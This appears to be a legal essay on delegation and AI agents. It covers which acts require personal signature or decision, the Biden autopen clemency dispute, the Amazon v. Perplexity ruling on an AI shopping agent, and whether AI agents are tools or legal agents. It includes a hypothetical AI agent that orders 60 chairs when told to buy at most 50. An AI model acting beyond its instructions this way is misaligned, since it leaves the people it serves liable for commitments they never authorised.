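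The result resembles the American advice on signing bills, which also separates the decision from the signature. The detention was unlawful because the Secretary of State at the time had not considered the case, and signing the order with an autopen would not have cured that. Article 4(2) allowed a junior minister to sign the order. Hilary Benn, the Northern Ireland Secretary, confused the decision with the signature in a written statement to Parliament, *The Northern Ireland Troubles Bill* (Benn, 2025), which said the detention was unlawful because the Secretary of State had not personally signed the order.

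Some earlier judges had suggested that courts should presume Carltona applies unless Parliament indicates otherwise. In Adams, Lord Kerr doubted this, in remarks that do not bind later courts, and preferred to look in each case at the legislation's wording and structure and the importance of the subject. That approach is fair to the detainee but makes it harder for officials to predict which decisions a minister must make personally.

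The British government thinks the Supreme Court was wrong. Policy Exchange's *Misjudging Parliaments reversal of the Supreme Courts judgment in R v Adams*, a paper by a think tank critical of the judgment, explains that Parliament designed two sections of a 2023 Act to reverse it retrospectively. The High Court then held those sections incompatible with the European Convention on Human Rights, according to The Irish Times' *New UK legislation moves to block payouts to Gerry Adams* (2025). Benn's Northern Ireland Troubles Bill aims to reverse the judgment in a different way. As he described it in November 2025, the Bill would treat a junior minister's detention order as always having been the Secretary of State's. The Bill has passed its second reading in the House of Lords but is not yet law, according to The Irish Times' *Troubles legislation passes second reading in House of Lords despite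 Conservative amendment* (2026).

Benn's change would let more people make the decision, but they would all be ministers. Carltona covers "responsible officials", and it is hard to see how software could be one, since it has no post in the department and the minister cannot discipline it for a careless decision. A government that wants software to make a minister's decisions would probably need a statute that allows it. An official with power to decide can still have an AI agent prepare the file. If the official then adopts the agent's recommendation without thinking about it, a court may doubt whether the official decided anything. Automated official letters raise the same problem.

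### When only one person may use the key

The USPTO's *Signature Requirements Related to Acceptance of Electronic Signatures for Patent Correspondence* (2024) allows people to sign with commercial software such as DocuSign, but requires the person whose name appears to enter the signature personally. A secretary may not type it in, even on the lawyer's direct instructions. A patent lawyer with an infected hand therefore could not have a typist enter the signature, as the Indiana lawyer did in 1905.

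The USPTO applies the same rule to AI. According to its guidance, software may complete forms and upload documents, but it may not apply a person's signature. It also may not have its own account on the office's filing systems, and a lawyer may not register it as a member of the support staff. People may not share their accounts either, so a lawyer should not lend one to an AI agent. The guidance does not have the force of law, but it is based on regulations that do, and the USPTO's *Artificial intelligence resources* page lists it as current.

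The office says it requires a personal signature because a natural person should oversee each submission. The signature supports the duty to check, but it cannot guarantee that the signer has read the submission.

American rules on electronic prescriptions for controlled drugs are much more detailed. The eCFR's *Electronic Prescriptions* (2010), as in force in August 2026, lets a doctor's agent enter the details of a prescription, but only the doctor may sign it. To sign, the doctor must give two of three proofs of identity: something the doctor knows, such as a password; a biometric, such as a fingerprint; and a physical token separate from the computer. The doctor must keep sole possession of the token and must not let anyone else use it or enter the password. A doctor who does not report a lost token within one business day of discovering the loss may be held responsible for prescriptions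 that somebody else signs with it.

The rules are also meant to make doctors look at what they sign. The prescribing software must display the patient, the drug, the strength, the quantity and the directions while the doctor signs. If anyone changes these details after the doctor has marked the prescription as ready, the doctor must review it again. A doctor may sign several prescriptions at once only if they are for the same patient and the doctor has marked each one as ready, so a doctor could not follow Rankin's advice and sign once for a whole list of patients.

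An AI agent that controls the doctor's computer might be able to click through all these screens, but it could not lawfully complete the signature. If any required function is disabled at the time of signing, the prescription is not valid, even if the treatment is sensible.

The European Union instead grades electronic signatures by how secure they are. Under *Regulation (EU) No 910/2014* (2014), usually called eIDAS, an *advanced* signature has to identify the signatory, who must be a natural person, and reveal any later change to the document. It must also be made with signing data, in practice a cryptographic key, that the signatory can "with a high level of confidence" use under their "sole control". A *qualified* signature is an advanced signature that also uses a certified device and a certificate from an approved provider. It has the same legal effect as a handwritten signature.

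The Regulation allows an approved provider to hold the signatory's key on a remote device and manage it for them, so sole control does not require physical possession. This leaves room for a weak argument that a person who gives an AI agent the PIN still controls the key and is only using a more elaborate tool. It is weak because a qualified device must let the signatory reliably protect the key "against use by others", and giving the PIN to a cloud service makes it easier for the service's staff, or a hacker, to sign. The Regulation does not mention AI agents, so a court would have to settle the point.

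A signature made without the signer's sole control may still have legal effect. A court must not reject an electronic signature solely because it is electronic or falls short of the qualified standard, so a European firm's order for chairs could still bind it. The signature is more likely to fail when national law requires a qualified signature for the transaction.

Companies can also use an electronic seal, which shows where a document came from and that nobody has altered it. An advanced seal must use a key under the company's "control", not its "sole control". That suits an AI agent better, because several employees or systems can work under one company's control. But a qualified seal only creates a presumption about the document's origin and integrity, whereas a qualified signature counts as a handwritten one.

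### A short test

An act is non-delegable if a capable and honest human assistant could not lawfully finish it alone. An assistant could buy 50 chairs for a firm, for example, but could not swear an affidavit about records that only the employer had read. When an act is non-delegable, three further questions determine how much of the job an AI agent can do.

If a signature would be misleading when the signer had not looked at the paper, the signer has to check the paper against the sources before it goes out. An AI agent may draft the paper, collect the evidence, flag citations that it cannot find in a law library and queue the paper for the signer. The queue should be short enough for a person to read.

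When the law requires a particular office-holder to decide, an AI agent may still assemble the file, summarise the arguments, draft an order for each possible outcome and remind the office-holder of the deadline. Once the office-holder has decided, the agent may also apply the signature, if the law allows someone else to do that.

If a rule forbids sharing the password, token or account, the AI agent may still fill in the form, where the system's rules allow it, and remind the person that it needs signing. The agent must stop at the signing screen. The person should not give it the password even for a document they have read in full, because the rule requires them to keep the password to themselves as well as to read the document.

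A patent filing needs both a check and a personal signature, so the lawyer has to read the paper and then sign it.

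## Approving criteria instead of each act: the Biden clemency warrants

Only the President can pardon federal crimes. A pardon generally cancels the effects of a conviction, while a commutation leaves the conviction in place and reduces the sentence. Both are forms of clemency, and the document that records a grant is called a warrant. Near the end of his term, Joe Biden commuted the sentences of nearly 4,000 federal convicts by approving criteria rather than each name. His staff worked out who met the criteria, and an autopen signed the warrants.

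Similarly, someone who gives an AI agent a standing instruction approves criteria and leaves the software to find what fits them. The dispute over Biden's warrants is the closest human parallel because it is about whether choices other people made under his criteria were still his decisions.

### How the White House produced the warrants

At the start of Biden's term, his staff expected him to sign pardons by hand. An early memo quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Biden's team wanted him to sign pardons by hand, not autopen* listed "pardon letters" among the documents that needed his original signature. He signed his son Hunter's pardon by hand in December 2024. After the political backlash to that pardon, the White House hurried to find more groups of people who might receive clemency, according to Axios' *Scoop*, which cites internal emails and people familiar with the process.

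According to Axios' *Biden defends frequent autopen use at end of term*, Biden and his aides told The New York Times in July 2025 that he had signed off on the criteria for the large groups after discussing the matter at length with aides. They said he had not approved every individual. His staff applied the criteria and drew up the lists.

Biden gave his decisions orally, and junior assistants recorded them in short notes, known in the White House as "blurbs". Some of the assistants had not been at the meetings and relied on what senior officials told them, according to the Washington Examiner's *Biden’s staff approved mass last-minute pardons with autopen* (2025). Jeff Zients, the chief of staff, and Ed Siskel, the White House counsel, approved the notes and sent them to Stefanie Feldman, the staff secretary, who controlled the autopen.

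On 7 January 2025, when colleagues asked Feldman to use the autopen for an executive order, she asked when Biden had approved it. On 16 January they asked her to use it for commutations in crack cocaine cases. She replied that she would need an email confirming that Biden "signs off on the specific documents when they are ready", Axios reports. Her condition was stricter than approval of the criteria because it required Biden to approve the finished documents.

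On 19 January, his last full day in office, Biden met aides about a different kind of clemency, pardons for named people. They included General Mark Milley, five members of Biden's family and Anthony Fauci, who had advised him on COVID-19. Tapper and Grayer's *GOP-led Oversight Committee says Biden pardons signed by autopen are ‘void’* describes what a congressional committee found about the next few hours. Siskel and Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, told Zients's aide Rosa Po what Biden had decided. Po telephoned Zients, who authorised her to send an email in his name. The email reached the staff secretary's office, where somebody had the pardons signed by autopen. Zients later said he did not know who had operated it.

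Po sent the email at 10:31 p.m. It began "I approve the use of the autopen" and listed the pardons this covered. The "I" was Zients, so the email is good evidence that he approved using the machine but only indirect evidence that Biden had decided on the pardons. To find out whether Biden had, an investigator would have to ask the people who were at the meeting.

News reports give very different totals for Biden's clemency grants, mainly because some count people and others count documents. Biden granted clemency to 4,245 people in four years, 96% of them in the last three and a half months. He commuted about 1,500 sentences on one day in December 2024 and 2,490 on 17 January 2025, which together account for the figure of nearly 4,000. But one warrant can cover a long list of people, and The New York Times counted only 25 warrants. The Washington Examiner wrote that the autopen had signed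 "hundreds", probably because it confused warrants with recipients.

Biden said he used the machine because "we're talking about a whole lot of people". The smaller number weakens that explanation, since anyone can sign 25 documents in a few minutes. But signing them by hand would not have shown that he had considered 4,000 cases.

### Who counted as nonviolent

Biden announced that the 2,490 commutations were for people "convicted of nonviolent drug offenses who are serving disproportionately long sentences". The next day Bradley Weinsheimer, an associate deputy attorney general who worked on ethics, told the White House that calling the recipients nonviolent was "untrue, or at least misleading". He complained that the White House had not given the Justice Department a reasonable chance to vet the candidates, despite repeated requests. His team had still identified 19 people as "highly problematic",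 and Biden had granted clemency to 16 of them. One had pleaded guilty to charges related to murder after killing a woman and her two-year-old daughter. Weinsheimer wrote that he had "no idea if the president was aware of these backgrounds".

If the announcement matches the criteria that Biden approved, part of the problem was that the word "nonviolent" was ambiguous. It could describe either the crime that the clemency covered or the person who received it. A drug dealer with an old conviction for assault would qualify under the first reading but not the second. Weinsheimer objected both to people who had been violent during the crime and to people with a history of violence, but only the first group clearly falls outside the announced wording. If Biden did not choose between the two readings, his staff had to.

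Sixteen people are well under 1% of 2,490, although the department had little time to look and may have missed others. *Biden clemency blitz left DOJ scrambling as many commutations bypassed normal vetting* (Schemmel, 2026) reports on internal emails in which Justice Department officials tried, after the announcements, to interpret and correct grants that had bypassed the Office of the Pardon Attorney, which normally processes clemency.

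### The investigations

In October 2025, the Republican majority on the House Oversight Committee published a 93-page report on Biden's use of the autopen. The committee's *Oversight Committee Releases Report on the Biden Autopen Presidency* (2025) summarises the report's findings that Biden had declined mentally and physically, that his aides had hidden this, and that they had exercised presidential authority without his direct authorisation. The report called the approval of the last pardons a "game of telephone". It deemed void every action signed by autopen unless there was written approval from the time that could be traced to Biden's own consent.

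The committee found poor records, but Tapper and Grayer note that it cited no direct evidence that someone other than Biden made the decisions, and that it did not subpoena him. KTLA likewise reported that the committee could not point to a specific occasion when staff used the autopen without his authorisation. The committee also could not cancel a pardon, because the Supreme Court has held that Congress cannot modify or reduce the President's clemency power.

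The committee's Democrats replied the same day that none of the 14 former officials the committee interviewed could confirm that anyone had used the autopen for clemency without Biden's knowledge or authorisation (House Oversight Committee Democrats, 2025). Zients described "many, many meetings" about pardons. This is real evidence, but most of it comes from people whose own conduct was under investigation. Three of the 14 also refused to answer questions, citing their right not to incriminate themselves, though this does not prove guilt.

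The Democrats' better argument was that Republicans were being inconsistent. James Comer, the committee's chairman, said that "the president himself has to know who he's pardoning". But on his first day back in office, Donald Trump had granted clemency to more than 1,500 people over the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, and had said that going through the cases one by one would be "very, very cumbersome".

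On 2 December 2025, Trump declared on social media that all documents signed by Biden's autopen were "null, void, and of no further force or effect". This probably had no legal effect. In *No, Donald Trump can’t unilaterally revoke Biden ‘autopen’ pardons* (Jacobson, 2025), legal scholars say that nobody can undo a valid pardon. A federal court said in 1869 that a complete pardon can no more be revoked than any other completed act. To test the question, the government would have to re-arrest or prosecute a recipient. That person would then produce the warrant, and the Justice Department "would have to prove that Biden did not authorize the pardon", according to Brian Kalt, a law professor. The House committee had assumed the reverse, that an action was void unless someone could show that Biden took it.

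Trump also ordered an investigation of Biden's aides in June 2025, and federal prosecutors in Washington took it up. In March 2026 The New York Times reported that they had dropped the case. A source told CBS News that they had never found a "legal hook" for it (*Probe into autopen use by Biden and aides closed*). A day after the first report, a senior Justice Department official told the Washington Examiner that the investigation was still active and concerned what the aides had done, not whether an autopen is lawful (*DOJ officials say Biden autopen investigation has not closed despite reports*, 2026). The official said that "smart people" did not regard using the machine as illegal. No later report appears to have settled which account was right.

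As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on the warrants. In a June opinion piece, *How Bulletproof Are Joe Biden's Pardons?*, Green (2026) urged the government to test them and complained that nobody had been re-arrested and nothing had changed since Trump's declaration.

### Does the President have to choose each name?

The Constitution requires a signature on a bill but not on a pardon, which gives Biden's defenders an advantage that Barack Obama lacked with the Patriot Act extension. *Are Biden pardons 'void' because he used an autopen?* (Sherman and Jacobson, 2025) reports that in the nineteenth century the secretary of state or his clerks often signed pardons in the President's name. Alfred Wheat, who had approved printed signatures on postmasters' commissions, advised in 1929 that a pardoned man's document "need not have the president's autograph".

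A federal appeals court went further in *James Rosemond v. Richard Hudgins* (Agee, 2024). Rosemond was serving several life sentences for crimes related to drug trafficking and a murder. Two of his supporters, the former football player Jim Brown and his wife Monique, swore that Trump had discussed the case with them by phone in December 2020. They said that Trump told them "I want to do this" and "I'm gonna do it", and that he told people in the room to get Rosemond home for Christmas. Trump signed warrants for 193 other people before he left office a month later, but none for Rosemond.

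The court held that a President can grant clemency without putting anything in writing, for example by announcing it at a press conference. But Rosemond still lost because, even if the Browns had reported every word accurately, Trump had said what he wanted to happen, not that he was commuting the sentence. The Browns' belief that he had commuted it was irrelevant because they had no power to do so themselves.

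The judges also could not tell what Trump had meant to grant. A commutation to time served may cancel fines and supervision after release or leave them in place. If the court had chosen between these, it would have been using the President's power itself.

Rosemond's case helps Biden because it suggests that his spoken approval could be enough. The people on Biden's lists also have signed warrants, which Rosemond did not, so they start in a much stronger position. But the case also hurts Biden, because if judges may not fill in the terms of an incomplete decision, a critic can reasonably ask why White House aides may. Wheat wrote in 1929 that the method of recording a pardon was "a mere detail", but also, in the same sentence, that "Nobody but the President can exercise the power".

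The older advice on mechanical signatures also gives the critics some support. Wheat and J. Lee Rankin could accept a mechanical signature because, under their advice, the President had already chosen each person by name.

Critics also point to a memo in which White House lawyers wrote that in an earlier round of clemency, Vice President Kamala Harris's approval had been "sufficient to obtain [Biden's] approval". The Daily Signal's *New Docs Blow Open Biden Autopen Scandal, Cast Spotlight on Harris* reports that the Trump White House read this as evidence that Biden was outsourcing his decisions. It could equally mean that he trusted her advice and then approved the grants himself, as Presidents often do with advisers.

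Yet a strict requirement to choose every name would invalidate the mass amnesties that Presidents have granted after wars, since they presumably didn't know every soldier. When a President pardons everyone who committed a certain offence, the President has decided each case, even without knowing who the people are, because nobody else chooses who is included. The argument is weaker if the President's words leave that choice to somebody else.

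### How much judgement the criteria leave

The dispute therefore depends less on the number of names than on how much judgement officials must still use after the President approves the criteria. One can estimate this by imagining two careful officials working separately from the same instruction and files. If they would produce the same list, the President has in effect chosen the people on it; otherwise, the officials have made some of the choices.

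Officials given a list of names only have to copy it, and their worst possible mistakes are misspelling a name or leaving one out.

A mechanical rule takes more work but hardly any more judgement. Suppose a President commutes sentences to ten years for every prisoner who has already served ten and whose only conviction is under a particular drug statute. The officials may need weeks to go through the records, but they should agree, and if they don't, one of them has made a mistake that a third person could find. Trump's clemency for the Capitol attack was fairly close to this, since court records show who had been convicted of what. But it covered offences "relating to" events at or near the Capitol, so somebody has to decide which offences are related.

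"Disproportionately long" is a vague standard. One official might think 15 years is too long for selling crack cocaine and another might think it about right, and neither would be misreading the instruction. Whether a prisoner goes free could then depend on which official reviews the file. If the President must decide clemency personally, this is the main objection to approving criteria, and the officials' good faith does not answer it.

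But the President can fix this by approving the result. If the staff apply a vague standard, bring back a list and explain how they reached it, and the President tells them to issue it, he has adopted the list even if he hasn't read every name. Similarly, people adopt long contracts they have only skimmed. Feldman was asking for this kind of approval on 16 January. If Biden gave it for the final documents, the vagueness of the criteria matters much less. If he approved only the criteria, the warrants for people a plain rule would have covered are on firmer ground than those that depended on an aide's opinion.

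Courts may never sort the warrants this way. The difference would be very hard to prove years later, and a judge would be reluctant to send someone back to prison over a discussion between the President and his aides that the prisoner knew nothing about.

### The same problem with a standing instruction

The firm that tells its AI agent to buy 50 chairs at no more than $200 each has given a partly mechanical instruction. Any two buyers would agree on whether a chair costs more than $200, but they might well disagree about which chair to buy, because the firm hasn't specified comfort, colour or durability.

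That gap could be a defect in a President's clemency decision. It usually is not one for a firm, because private people and companies may let others decide for them. Isaac Clason could have told his broker to buy rye whenever the price seemed good, and Gordon Ramsay's father-in-law chose which documents to sign with the machine. The constitutional objection to Biden's warrants therefore mostly does not apply to shopping, bookings or ordinary business contracts, but it does apply to acts that cannot be delegated, such as swearing an affidavit.

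Vagueness can have the opposite effect for a private principal. Leaving more to the staff makes it easier to argue that the President did not make the decision, but leaving more to a buyer makes it harder for a firm to say that the buyer went too far. Suppose the firm had asked for "decent chairs at a sensible price" and the AI agent had ordered 50 at $260. The firm may think this is too much, but it would struggle to show that $260 was outside an instruction that gave no figure. With the $200 limit, it could show this easily, so a firm that wants to be able to object later should give numbers.

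The firm has almost the same problem of proof. In a dispute, it may have to show what it approved, when, and in what words, perhaps months after someone typed the instruction. Rosemond's case shows why the wording matters. A manager who writes "we want new chairs before Christmas" may be describing a plan, but software could treat the message as an order to buy. A court would apply contract law instead of the rules on clemency, but it would face the same ambiguity about whether the manager had decided anything yet.

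A problem like the one with the blurbs arises if an AI agent condenses an hour of conversation with a manager into a two-line task and a second program places an order from those two lines. The summary is much better evidence of how the software interpreted the conversation than of what the manager said, just as a note by an assistant who did not attend a meeting is weak evidence of what Biden decided there. Investigators in Biden's case could question the people who had been in the room. If the manager's own messages are gone, the only witness to the conversation is the manager, who may by then have a motive to remember it differently.

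## Whether an AI agent is a tool or an agent in law

A firm may let another person choose its chairs, but software might not qualify as an agent in law. Suppose the firm tells its AI agent to buy up to 50 chairs and it orders 60. If the software is a tool, the firm itself ordered 60, much as if its owner had typed the wrong number, and the firm has to plead a mistake. If the software is a legal agent, the firm can also argue that the agent had no authority to order more than 50. The seller would then have to prove apparent authority or ratification.

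The label makes no difference to an order for 50 chairs at $190, which binds the firm either way.

### Why a program is not a legal agent

A comment to section 1.04 of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* states that a computer program can be neither a principal nor an agent, and that at present "computer programs are instrumentalities of the persons who use them". *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) describes this as the apparent consensus but lists several scholars who reject it.

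Deborah DeMott, who was responsible for drafting the Restatement as its Reporter, explains the reasoning behind the rule in *Agency Law in Cyberspace*. Both parties to an agency relationship must be legal persons, meaning that they can hold rights and owe obligations. Companies and governments qualify, but a program does not, so the common law classes it with typewriters, calculators and fax machines.

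Intelligence has little to do with whether something can be a legal agent. DeMott notes that a child with a minimum of physical and mental ability can be one, and can even make a contract for an adult that would not bind the child. So a bright twelve-year-old could buy the chairs as the firm's agent, but an AI agent could not, even if it negotiated better than most adults.

Kolt points out that the words "at present" suggest that better technology could change the rule. DeMott's reasoning makes that less likely. Companies are legal persons because the law made them so, not because of their abilities, and the law would presumably have to do the same for software.

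DeMott also says that the user of a malfunctioning program is in the same position as someone whose fax machine has broken, even if neither the designer nor the user foresaw the malfunction. She rejects the comparison with an employee on what lawyers call a "frolic", an outing of the employee's own. An employer does not have to pay for an injury that an employee causes on a frolic.

### The insurer's computer

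In the days of punched cards, American judges were already holding companies to what their computers did. Alfred Bockhorst's State Farm car insurance lapsed in August 1969 because he had not paid the premium. At about 12:45 a.m. on 4 October he had an accident that killed a pedestrian. Later that morning he posted a cheque for six months' premium to State Farm's local agent, Richard Dame, and told him about the accident. Dame collected the cheque at about 1 p.m. and sent it on to the regional office, but did not mention the accident or the time.

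Dame told a claims adjuster on the Monday, and the adjuster told the claims superintendent, who warned the division handling the cheque. According to trial testimony, staff had already entered the payment into the computer and could not remove it. The computer had no information about the accident and issued a notice that reinstated the policy from 12:01 a.m. on 4 October, 44 minutes before the crash. State Farm posted the notice on 10 October and did not tell Bockhorst until 18 November that he had no cover.

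In *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co. v. Bockhorst* (1972), State Farm argued that the notice was the unavoidable product of a machine and that the company had never chosen to insure Bockhorst. Judge Murrah of the Tenth Circuit Court of Appeals wrote that "if the computer does not think like a man, it is man's fault," and the court held that the policy covered the accident.

The decision is narrower than that line. The court found that State Farm had waived its right to refuse cover. A company can waive a right only if it knows the relevant facts, and State Farm did, because several of its employees had heard about the accident before the notice went out. It would probably also have lost if a clerk had typed the notice.

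Murrah also reasoned that a computer operates only on the information and directions that people give it, so he could trace this computer's error back to Dame's omissions. That was a fair description of an insurer's computer in 1969. But a firm that clearly asked for 50 chairs may have made no error, and the people who trained the AI model may have made none that anyone could identify. To hold the firm to 60 chairs, a court would need a reason that does not depend on fault, such as the fact that the firm, not the seller, chose to use the software.

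### Amazon v. Perplexity

The Ninth Circuit, in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026), was the first appeals court to consider the question for a modern AI agent, and it called the agent a tool. The case concerned Comet, a web browser that the AI company Perplexity released in 2025 with an optional AI agent called the Assistant, which can shop on Amazon for its user. According to the court, Comet runs on the user's own computer. When the user asks for a product, the Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon.

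Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive before the launch that Perplexity's AI products could not use the store, and it repeated this afterwards. Browsers identify themselves to websites with a short piece of text called a user-agent string. Perplexity decided not to use a string that would have revealed an active AI agent and let Amazon block it. The companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly altered the string after Amazon first blocked the Assistant.

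Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. On 9 March 2026, after indicating that it was a close call, the trial judge granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would have kept the Assistant out of Amazon's store until the case was decided. She thought Perplexity needed Amazon's permission even if the customers had given theirs, according to a law firm's summary, Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*. The order never took effect, because the appeals court paused it while considering Perplexity's appeal, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported on 17 March.

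On 4 August three judges of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, set the injunction aside. The federal Act punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and the judges took "whoever" to mean a person. In their view the Assistant, however advanced, was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so it could not be the one accessing the computer.

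That left the question of whether Perplexity had used the tool to get into Amazon's computers. Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address and card number at the checkout without anyone thinking that Apple has accessed the shop's website. Amazon replied that Safari does not act autonomously, whereas Perplexity's servers direct the Assistant, which Perplexity itself said "behaves like an efficient human shopper". The judges held that the *user* accesses Amazon, with the Assistant's help, and that Perplexity did not enter Amazon's servers merely by receiving screenshots and sending instructions.

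They found little help in the earlier cases. In 2016 the same court had held a company called Power Ventures liable under the Act because it kept causing messages to go out on Facebook through its users' accounts after Facebook had told it to stop. But the court had simply assumed that Power Ventures was accessing Facebook's computers. In another case, over a browser extension, a trial court had found no access, but that extension, unlike the Assistant, only collected data that Facebook had already sent to its users.

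The judges also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal statute in favour of the accused. If Perplexity was breaking into Amazon's computers, its customers might be guilty of helping it. The judges doubted that Congress had meant to expose people to prosecution for using a shopping assistant.

The judges expressly limited their ruling to the meaning of "access" in two computer-crime laws. They left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions in other contexts, such as a negligence claim. Because the ruling concerns a temporary order, they considered only whether Amazon was likely to win. The law firm Bristows wrote after the decision that the main case was continuing.

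The ruling also depends on how Perplexity built the Assistant. OpenAI's Dots each have their own computer in the cloud, so a shop may be dealing directly with a machine that OpenAI provides. That would greatly weaken the argument that only the user's computer accesses the shop. Cooley warns developers that agents carry more risk if they do not use the customer's computer as a relay.

The judges did not say whether a purchase through the Assistant binds the customer. It would be odd, though, to hold that the customer visited the shop but did not buy the goods. The decision therefore helps a seller who argues that the customer is bound, though it is not a precedent on contracts.

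### Whose tool it is, and what the shop may forbid

After the court called the Assistant a tool, it still had to decide who was using it. That is obvious with a rubber stamp, but the Assistant's customer sets the goal and Perplexity's servers supply instructions for reaching it, so both help direct it. The judges decided that the customer was using it on these facts. They left open whether a company could control its software so closely that the company would be the one gaining entry.

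McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomes the ruling as a better precedent than the one it replaced. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and runs the blog that published McCarthy's post, is less optimistic in his added comments. He compares the case to one about a service that recorded television programmes remotely, where the court held that customers made the copies because they pressed the button. He thinks courts will examine what each provider does for its users, and that a provider which crosses "some undefined and currently invisible line" will become the legally relevant actor. He expects inconsistent rulings and high legal costs.

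The judges also noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. A shop's terms could ban AI agents or require them to identify themselves. Customers agree to those terms when they open an account, so if the customer is the one who accesses the shop, the customer is also the obvious person to have broken them. The reasoning that helped Perplexity therefore puts its users at legal risk. A shop may prefer closing accounts to suing its own customers, but Goldman worries that people could get into serious legal trouble simply because they had not checked the rules of every site they visited.

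### The scholars' disagreement

Some scholars have argued since the 1990s that the law should treat certain programs as agents. Kolt quotes John Fischer, who wrote in 1997 that if a principal uses a computer in the same way as a human agent, the law should treat the two alike. The law of rubber stamps does not cover tools that exercise discretion or act against instructions. Matthew Scherer argued in 2018 that agency law suits software with discretion, because it already covers agents who choose how to do a job and sometimes do the opposite of what the principal asked.

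Samir Chopra and Laurence White made the case at greatest length in their 2011 book, *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents*. An article in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM* takes the same position, and argues that making a program a legal agent is less about giving rights to software than about protecting the people who use it and deal with it. The law on principals and agents is already well developed, and it safeguards both the user and the third party. This would appeal to the firm with 60 chairs, which could point to its instruction and say that the software had gone beyond it.

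Other scholars think agency law would make matters worse. Anthony Bellia wrote in 2001 that nobody would recognise the relationship between a person and a bot as one of principal and agent. Simon Chesterman makes a stronger objection, which Kolt also quotes, that agency law stops being useful at exactly the point where software becomes fast, autonomous and opaque. When an agent acts outside its actual or apparent authority, the principal is generally not liable and the agent must answer for the act, which software cannot do.

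Kolt suggests that the two camps might be reconciled by treating agency as a matter of degree, so that the case for applying agency law grows stronger as the software becomes more autonomous. This would be hard on sellers, because a furniture shop that receives an order cannot tell how autonomous the buyer's software is and should not have to find out to know whether it has a contract.

Kolt does not argue that AI agents are legal agents, but uses agency law and the economics of delegation to identify what can go wrong. His example is a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. This raises the same questions as hiring a human for the job, such as which platforms the agent may use, when it should check back, and whether it may pass work to other agents. But Kolt doubts that the usual remedies will work. Incentives such as bonuses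 may not change how software behaves, and a person may be unable to monitor an agent that acts so quickly. A human agent must also tell the principal about important facts that the agent knows or should know, but what an AI agent "knows" is still an open scientific question.

Desai and Riedl are more optimistic because they think engineers can constrain software as the threat of a lawsuit constrains humans. They treat agency law as a specification, a list of goals to meet and harms to avoid, and ask how to build software that satisfies it. Software cannot consent to a relationship or fear a penalty. But a developer can make it report to the user with "little room to disobey", whereas a human agent can always withhold information.

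They also argue that an AI agent cannot buy anything unless the seller cooperates, usually through an API, a channel that a company opens to other people's software. Amazon's experience weakens this argument, because the Assistant used its store through the customer's browser after Amazon had refused to cooperate. An engineer can certainly stop an AI agent from spending more than $10,000, but it is less clear that sellers can keep an agent out of their stores.

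In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin begin with harm rather than contracts. Much of the law makes liability depend on what someone intended. Ayres and Balkin point out that AI programs do not have intentions in the way that humans do, so people who use them to cause harm might escape liability. They want courts to apply objective standards instead. Although their title calls AI programs agents, they write in a summary of the article that the programs "are not the responsible actors", and that the law should look to the people and companies that design, deploy and use them.

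Their proposal would change contract law less than, say, defamation law, because courts already use outward evidence to judge whether a party intended to make a contract. A judge can ask how a reasonable seller would have understood the firm's order without asking what the software meant by it.

Gervais and Nay (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *The Phantom Agent*, starting from the debate about whether AI systems should be legal persons. They argue that courts can sometimes treat AI-generated conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, and then decide whom to attribute it to, without giving the system any legal status. In their view, this achieves the practical results that legal personhood is supposed to achieve.

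### Who loses under each label

If software is a tool, it has no legal authority that it could exceed. The firm's limit of 50 chairs is then a private setting on its own equipment. If the software orders more, the firm has to rely on the rules about mistake or theft, or on a statute about automated transactions. A large company can at least test the software and enforce limits through its payment system, but someone who pays $20 a month for an AI agent mostly has to accept it as supplied.

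If software is an agent rather than a tool, more of the risk moves to the seller, who also has less recourse than with a human agent. Suppose a human buyer orders 60 chairs for a firm without authority, and the firm has done nothing to suggest that the buyer had it. The order does not bind the firm, but the seller can sue the buyer. Anyone who claims to act for somebody else implicitly promises that they have the authority to do so, and must compensate the other side if they do not. Lawyers call this promise the implied warranty of authority. It would be worthless from an AI agent, because an AI agent has no money and nobody can sue it.

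If a court let the firm rely on the limits of the AI agent's authority when no one was liable on the warranty of authority, it would be applying only the part of agency law that favors the firm. The loss would fall on a seller who had never seen the instruction and had no say in the choice of software. Avoiding that result is the best practical reason for calling an AI agent a tool.

For the software itself to be liable, it would have to be a legal person with assets or insurance. Desai and Riedl warn that such a person could become a liability shield for the people behind it. A company could give a risky program no money, leaving the seller to sue a program that couldn't pay.

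Agency law's rules on disclosure do not fit well either. An agent who hides the existence of a principal becomes personally bound by the contract, because the seller was relying on the agent to pay. Amazon instead complained about a hidden agent, since it could see whose account was in use but not that software was doing the shopping.

A human agent also owes the principal a duty of loyalty, which software cannot owe. The agent must put the principal's interests first, so one who buys chairs for a principal and takes secret payments from the chair maker may have to hand over the money and pay damages. If an AI agent steered its users towards sellers that paid for this, the money would go to the company that runs it.

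### The company behind the software

Stern and Greenwood's suggestion that this company might be the user's legal agent therefore deserves more attention than it usually gets. The company is a legal person that can agree to act for someone and owe them loyalty, and it has money.

The user would still have to show that the company had agreed to act on the user's behalf and under the user's control. DeMott describes Batzel v. Smith, in which a business gave $8,000 to sponsor a website and a woman sued the business over a defamatory message that the site's operator had posted. The business hoped to benefit from the site but had no right to control what the operator published, so the operator was not its agent.

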